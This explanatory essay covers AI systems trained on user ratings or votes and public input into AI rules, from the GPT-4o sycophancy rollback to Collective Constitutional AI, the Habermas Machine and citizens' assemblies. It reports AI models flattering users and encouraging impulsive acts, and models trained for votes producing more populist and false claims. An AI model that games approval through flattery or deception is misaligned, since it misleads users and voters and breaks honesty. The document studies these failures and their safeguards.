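### When real users prefer the worse version

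On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. Among other changes, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. The usual automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users and released it.

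These were real people who had tried the product, so errors in simulated voters cannot explain the favorable trial. The users may also have been right about what they enjoyed. Their ratings measured how an answer felt at the time, but much of the harm would come later or be hard to notice. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

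### Training a model to win elections

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models are trained to win votes. They gave two small models, Qwen and Llama, the biographies of real political candidates and had them write campaign statements. Twenty simulated voters, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two statements for each candidate. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning statements. In a second method, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the voters' comments. GPT-4o checked the resulting statements for disinformation and populist language, such as claims that an enemy was attacking the Constitution.

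| Model and training | Vote share against untrained version | Statements with disinformation, before and after | Populist statements, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning statements | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama, winning statements | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

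The models had instructions to stay truthful, and nobody rewarded them for lying. The paper's summary reports a 4.9 percent gain in vote share alongside a 22.3 percent increase in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. The 22.3 percent is a relative increase, from 5.7 to 7.0 percent of statements.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by a life story. The trained models again gained votes, and populism rose by an average of 19.3 percent, but disinformation did not rise on average. The evidence that training for votes encourages populist language is therefore stronger than the evidence that it encourages falsehood.

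Real people judged only a separate sales task, where they preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56.2 percent of the time. The election results could partly reflect weaknesses in the simulated voters, who could not look anything up. El and Zou note that real audiences might punish made-up claims.

### Can AI systems persuade real voters?

Experiments suggest that chatbots can shift voters' preferences. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people talk to a chatbot that argued for a candidate in a national election. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The chatbots relied mainly on factual claims and evidence, some of which were wrong.

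In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues to find out what makes such chatbots persuasive. Additional training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27 percent. The same changes tended to make the models' claims less accurate. This evidence from real audiences supports El and Zou's concern, although both persuasion studies measured the attitudes people stated after a conversation, not how they voted.

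A model may also favor one side without being trained to persuade. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a language model advised 29 percent of a German sample to vote for the far-right AfD. A method based on experts' ratings of the parties would have recommended the party to 20 percent, and 15 percent said they had voted for it. The model may simply have placed the parties differently from the experts. The study did not test whether people would follow the model's recommendations.

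### Don't human politicians do the same?

Politicians also flatter voters, test slogans and make misleading promises. They have the same incentive, and their voters have the same limited time and knowledge. El and Zou did not compare their models with human campaign writers, so their results do not show that a trained model would mislead people more than a person in the same job.

But an AI designer is optimized for votes much more directly than a politician is. A politician gets an election result every few years and has to guess what caused it. Koster's designer received about 20 million simulated votes during training, and after each batch the computer calculated which small changes to the designer would win more votes. Politicians may also forgo votes because of their convictions or reputation, but a designer trained only on votes has no such restraint unless somebody builds it in.

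A single decision can also affect more people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophantic update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A chatbot can answer each person's objections privately, so rivals and journalists may never see what it wrote.

But developers can freeze an AI designer, run it on thousands of test cases and retrain it before anyone has to live under its rules, which nobody can do with a politician.

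### What would make the vote more reliable?

Having people vote after trying both rules is the best-supported safeguard. It corrects errors made by simulated voters, and it lets people judge from experience as well as from a description or a campaign message. The students in Dal Bó's experiment became much better at choosing between games once they had played them. But GPT-4o's users had also tried the new version, so experience is not enough when the harm is slow or hard to see.

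Delaying the vote gives slow effects time to appear. In the experiments with sanctions, people who judged by the first few rounds would have rejected the community that later earned more. The sycophancy episode also suggests that immediate ratings can mislead, but neither case is a direct comparison of designers trained on immediate votes with designers trained on delayed ones. With a delay, each new round of data takes longer to collect, and the delay won't help if voters never learn what happened.

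Developers can also measure outcomes separately from votes. Balaguer and colleagues found that their rule did about as well as the liberal egalitarian one on contributions, earnings and inequality, so it won slightly more votes without leaving the group poorer or more unequal. El and Zou's checks revealed changes that vote shares alone would not have shown. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if user trials look good. These measures work best when developers do not train the AI designer on them, since otherwise it may learn to exploit their errors too.

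A simple rule lets people look for tricks before they vote. Balaguer and colleagues say they could analyze their designer's payouts as they did only because it did not remember earlier rounds. Players in the shared-pool experiment rated the simple rule fairer than the AI planner. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that a trade-off between power and readability may be fundamental. But readability is a limited safeguard, because Dal Bó's students could read the payoff tables and still mispredicted how others would behave.

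Finally, developers can prevent the designer from influencing voters except through the rule itself. The Democratic AI designer could only divide the fund, so it could not talk to players or mislead them with slogans or claims about its rival. It also had no memory or information about which round it was, so it could not make its payouts more generous just before the vote. However, no experiment has compared otherwise identical designers with and without a way to campaign. A payout rule can still exploit what players notice, and a public vote also needs somebody to explain the options, preferably someone who gains nothing from the result.

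## Public votes on how AI systems should behave

Some projects have asked people to vote on how an AI system should behave. Two early projects trained models to vote on people's behalf. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues used Moral Machine data to build such a system for hypothetical dilemmas involving self-driving cars. WeBuildAI, published in 2019, helped a food charity in Pittsburgh decide which organization should receive each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff helped build models of their own priorities. The models ranked the possible recipients of each donation, and the system combined the rankings using the Borda count.

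More recent projects have asked people about the principles and answers of general-purpose chatbots.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 US adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The rules were for a "constitution", a list of written principles. In Anthropic's training method, a language model judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and its judgments replace many of the human labels in RLHF. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate such a list much more easily than the private choices of crowdworkers.

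*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the vote worked. The 1,002 participants roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and can add their own. The team supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicate, hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also removed some serious proposals, such as a duty to report illegal activity, because a written principle could not enable the model to carry them out.

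The team ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus". Polis first sorts participants into groups by how they voted, which produced two groups here. A statement's score is then

P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

with one more factor for each additional group. Suppose the groups contain 80 and 20 percent of the participants. A statement that 98 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller one support has 88 percent support overall, but it scores only 0.49. A statement with 86 percent support in each group scores 0.74, so it ranks higher despite having fewer supporters.

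This protects a minority from being outvoted, but only if the sorting puts its members in a group of their own. People who vote like everyone else on most statements but object strongly to two or three will probably be placed in a larger group, where their objections hardly change the score.

The team added statements in rank order until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The resulting cutoff was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85 percent support in each group if both were equally in favor. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no correct cutoff.

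Each statement gets a single score, so the ranking cannot contain a cycle, but it doesn't show which principle should prevail when two conflict. One of the team's opening statements was that the AI should protect free speech even when the content was offensive, and another was that it should not say racist or sexist things. Someone could agree with both, and Huang and colleagues left such conflicts for the model to resolve.

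### How the public's model behaved

The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's existing one, and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behavior than prohibited bad behavior.

The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a stereotype test. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness but slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness. Its lead of 22 Elo points corresponds to winning about 53 percent of comparisons.

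The public model's answers to political survey questions matched those of real Americans less closely than the standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the result doesn't mean the process failed, since people can want an impartial chatbot without wanting it to share their politics. The public model answered factual questions more readily, though. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

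These differences are consistent with those between the constitutions, but the team had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. The team also wrote some prompts to bring out contrasts.

Huang and colleagues were encouraged by how much people agreed. On the typical statement, people split about 87 percent to 13. By contrast, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, a 2026 study, calls the agreement behind a single aligned model an illusion and reports open disagreement over safety restrictions and over how human an AI should seem. Both findings may be right, because people who agree that an AI should be respectful can still disagree about whether a particular joke is respectful, a possibility Huang and colleagues also raise. Even with broad agreement, people who rejected the chosen principles would get the same model as everyone else.

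### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries for their views. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices, but did not vote on the Model Spec itself.

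To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers by the Spec's principles. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time on average. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

An average of 80 percent could come from very different patterns of agreement. Everyone might agree with the Spec four times out of five, or four-fifths of people might always agree with it while a permanent minority never does. The figure also depends, as OpenAI acknowledges, on how the ranking model interprets the Spec, which leaves a lot open.

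OpenAI then used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a language model proposed new wording and kept any that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed that people would want a model to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but no researcher could read the responses of a much larger public.

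OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some changes, postponing others and rejecting the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the adopted changes included updated guidance on political content. OpenAI did not adopt proposals to allow more tailored political content and erotica. It did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have approved them.

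A good argument for some kind of review is that participants judged one conversation at a time, and a persuasive political message that seems harmless in one conversation may be harmful if a chatbot sends versions of it to millions of people. Dal Bó's students made a similar mistake when they judged a tax without working out how everyone else would respond to it. But a review by the company also lets it reject a popular change for commercial reasons. The exercise is a consultation rather than an election. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a broad group of the company's own staff approves every update, with public feedback as one influence among several.

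### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind used voting in a different way, to decide what an AI system should write on behalf of a group. Their system, the Habermas Machine, takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It drafts statements that people with opposing views might all accept, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes the procedure:

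1. Members of a small group each write a paragraph giving their opinion.
2. A language model drafts a number of group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best drafts.
5. The members rank the selected statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system drafts and selects revised statements in the same way, and the members vote again.

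The members finally choose between the original winner and the revised one. All this takes about 15 minutes.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which, like ranked pairs, uses the sizes of the majorities to resolve cycles. The strength of a chain of majorities is the size of its smallest majority. In the 30/40/30 example, B beats C and C beats A, each by 70 to 30, so the chain from B to A has a strength of 70. A's direct majority over B is only 60, so B ranks above A. B also ranks above C, because its direct majority over C is 70 and the chain from C to B through A has a strength of only 60. B therefore wins.

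When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements. Social choice theory was therefore useful in practice, although the result doesn't show that Schulze was better than another sensible voting rule. The method also uses only rankings, whereas an earlier version added up predicted strengths of preference, which can reward people who exaggerate.

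*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people. Participants preferred an AI system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups disagreed less after using the system, but not after unmediated discussions.

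The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to how many people held them. The statements revised after people's criticisms gave the minority more than its proportional share. The procedure thus protected minorities to some extent, even though the voting rule has no special provision for them. But this protection depends on accurate predictions. If the second model misreads people who write in nonstandard English, it will predict their votes wrongly in the simulated election, and the drafts they would have liked may never reach the group.

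### Who should have a vote

The projects gave the vote to very different people.

| Project | Voters | What they judged | Counting method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine system | Website visitors | Outcomes of car accidents | A voting rule applied to a merged model | A demonstration |
| WeBuildAI | People connected with one charity | Possible recipients of food | Borda | Recommendations for each donation |
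| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Short statements of principle | Group-aware consensus | An experimental model |
| OpenAI's consultation | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Four answers to each prompt | Comparison with the Spec, then internal review | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Habermas Machine | Members of small groups | Drafts of a shared statement | Schulze | A statement for each group |

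The choice of voters can reverse a result even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 60 percent of Americans want chatbots to write one-sided political material on request, but only 30 percent of people elsewhere do. A vote among Americans would approve it. A sample with one-third Americans, like OpenAI's, would reject it by 60 to 40. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so a worldwide vote would reject it by 69 to 31. (The opinions are invented.)

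The people who label training data are also voters in effect, though developers rarely call them that. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes evidence from 2023 that RLHF moves models toward the opinions of liberal, well-educated and higher-income Americans and away from those of older and religious people. This suggests the choice of labelers matters, but a proper test would repeat the same training with different groups of labelers. Huang and colleagues say an international sample might have produced different principles, but they leave that for future work. They also chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for any group.

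A vote cannot settle who may vote, because someone has to choose the voters for that vote too. The reason for holding a vote offers some guidance. One justification Baum discusses is that people deserve a say in decisions that affect them, which seems to give everyone affected a claim to a vote, including people who never use the product. Another is that crowds make better decisions, in which case excluding people who know nothing about the subject may be sensible. But Baum points out that "better" then needs a definition that does not come from the vote.

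In trials for Anthropic's project, people unfamiliar with generative AI gave unusable answers, so the team screened them out. Screening probably improved the statements, but it may have excluded much of the public, since only 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023.

Some people affected by AI systems cannot vote. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Parents may look after their children's interests, but future generations have no such representatives among today's voters, and they may greatly outnumber everyone alive now. Conitzer and colleagues suggest appointing people to speak for small children and animals, although someone would have to choose those people and decide how many votes they get.

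Including everyone also has risks. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, and users soon taught it to be obscene. But excluding people for having bad values requires a judgment about which values are bad, which is what the vote was supposed to settle. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum adds that someone could change the result by changing who makes up society, through birth policy or even genocide.

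### Should people talk before they vote?

The political scientist James Fishkin describes a conflict among three democratic aims: counting everyone equally, including as many people as possible, and having them think carefully about the issue. A mass vote achieves the first two. A small assembly of randomly chosen citizens can count its members equally and give them time to think, but it leaves nearly everyone out. Open online discussions can include many people and a lot of argument, but the best-organized participants tend to dominate.

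Discussion can correct mistakes that would otherwise be counted in the vote. It might also make cycles rarer, if people came to agree on the main issue and could then place the options along a single line. But it weakens Condorcet's argument for trusting a large majority, because a persuasive speaker or a biased briefing can mislead all the participants at once.

Reaching agreement can also take a long time. In the United States, patients, doctors and officials took 20 years to agree on a ten-variable formula for allocating donated kidneys, though doctors and patient groups praised the result.

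The Habermas Machine is meant to speed up discussion, and it combines discussion with voting because people vote at several points. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the relationships people form when they deliberate. Members of a Habermas Machine group send their opinions to the system, so they may reach an acceptable statement without having learned to deal with each other.

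*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a study from November 2026, goes further by having AI agents discuss policy on people's behalf. It compares this with a group chat in which people themselves talk to AI agents, and with a single AI that writes policy without public input. The researchers also asked people whether their agent had represented them accurately and whether it had said things they would not say. These questions matter because models imitated individual people poorly in the earlier studies of simulated voters.

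Other recent projects bring people together directly. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, lists a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish, a set of panels in Utah, and a program that began as a partnership between Meta and Stanford and now involves several AI companies. Rose, who used to work at Meta, proposes that the public set values and priorities while experts handle the technical work. OpenAI's review shows how hard it is to separate the two. Judging tailored political messages involves both estimating how far they would sway people, which is a technical question, and deciding how much of that influence to tolerate, which is a question of values.

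Rose also cites Taiwan, where public trust in government rose from 9 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2020 as the government introduced digital consultations. Much else changed during those six years, so the figures do not show how much of the increase the consultations caused.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* objects to the field's focus on temporary assemblies and recommends studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together. One practical reason to agree is that a disbanded assembly can do little if a company ignores its advice.

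### A citizens' council to choose constitutions

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a more permanent body with some power over AI companies. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would train for three months and then serve for two years. It would choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organizations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. The federal government would buy only models trained on one of the three. Companies could ignore the council if they gave up federal contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so and thinks that many private customers would adopt the same standard.

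The council would choose among complete documents. This avoids one weakness of Anthropic's project, because a good constitution would already specify how to handle conflicts between principles. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, would also test models trained on each constitution, so members could judge how the models behaved as well as how the documents read.

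However, a council of 100 is small enough to misrepresent the public by chance. If 45 percent of the public holds a certain view, a majority of a purely random council will hold it about 13 percent of the time. A group that makes up 1 percent of the population will be absent from 37 percent of such councils. Choosing members to match the population's age, region and other traits would reduce these risks but not eliminate them.

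The voting rule would also affect which constitutions win. If each member votes for three constitutions and the top three win, 51 members who vote together can choose all three. Under a proportional method, any group with more than a quarter of the members could choose one. But companies would decide which of the three to use, so they could all avoid the minority's choice. A company whose existing constitution was among the three would not have to change anything.

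CAISI would have considerable influence too, because it would help prepare the training materials and would analyze every submission. Dal Bó's experiment showed that a selection of true evidence can reverse a majority. If Frazier is right that the standard would spread beyond federal contracts, people in other countries would use models whose values 100 Americans had chosen. Frazier accepts that the plan has flaws and presents it as a starting point.

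### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let the People Set the Pace of Frontier AI*, want citizens to help decide how fast companies develop the most powerful systems. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half the voters in a September 2026 poll said AI was moving too fast. But such a poll does not show what pace people would choose after considering the downsides, or how anyone could enforce it.

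Landemore, a political scientist, and Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a situation in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but each needs to trust the others to do so. In an example with invented numbers, two AI companies can each slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 4. Racing gives a company 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone gives it 0. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability q, it expects 4q from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it should slow down only if q is above 75 percent.

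On this view, companies and governments need reliable evidence that their rivals are slowing down and a witness all sides believe, not a world authority to force them to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access to their systems, but Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators the companies engage could reassure a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both companies and governments.

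Landemore and Tang's argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If racing against a rival that had slowed down were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would do better by racing even if it trusted the other to slow down. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because racing might end in disaster for everyone, including the leader. A government that considered the danger small and the military advantage large would disagree, and an assembly could help only by changing that government's mind.

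The assembly would also have to be credible to both the US and Chinese governments. If it allocated seats by population, about 4 in 100 would go to Americans and 17 to people in China. Either government might reject that division or doubt that the other country's members could speak freely.

Time is another difficulty. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes the ideal as meetings in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly and perhaps local referendums, but warns that there may not be enough time. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests a narrower role that would suit emergencies better. An assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do, let them act quickly within those limits, and later review whether they acted legitimately.
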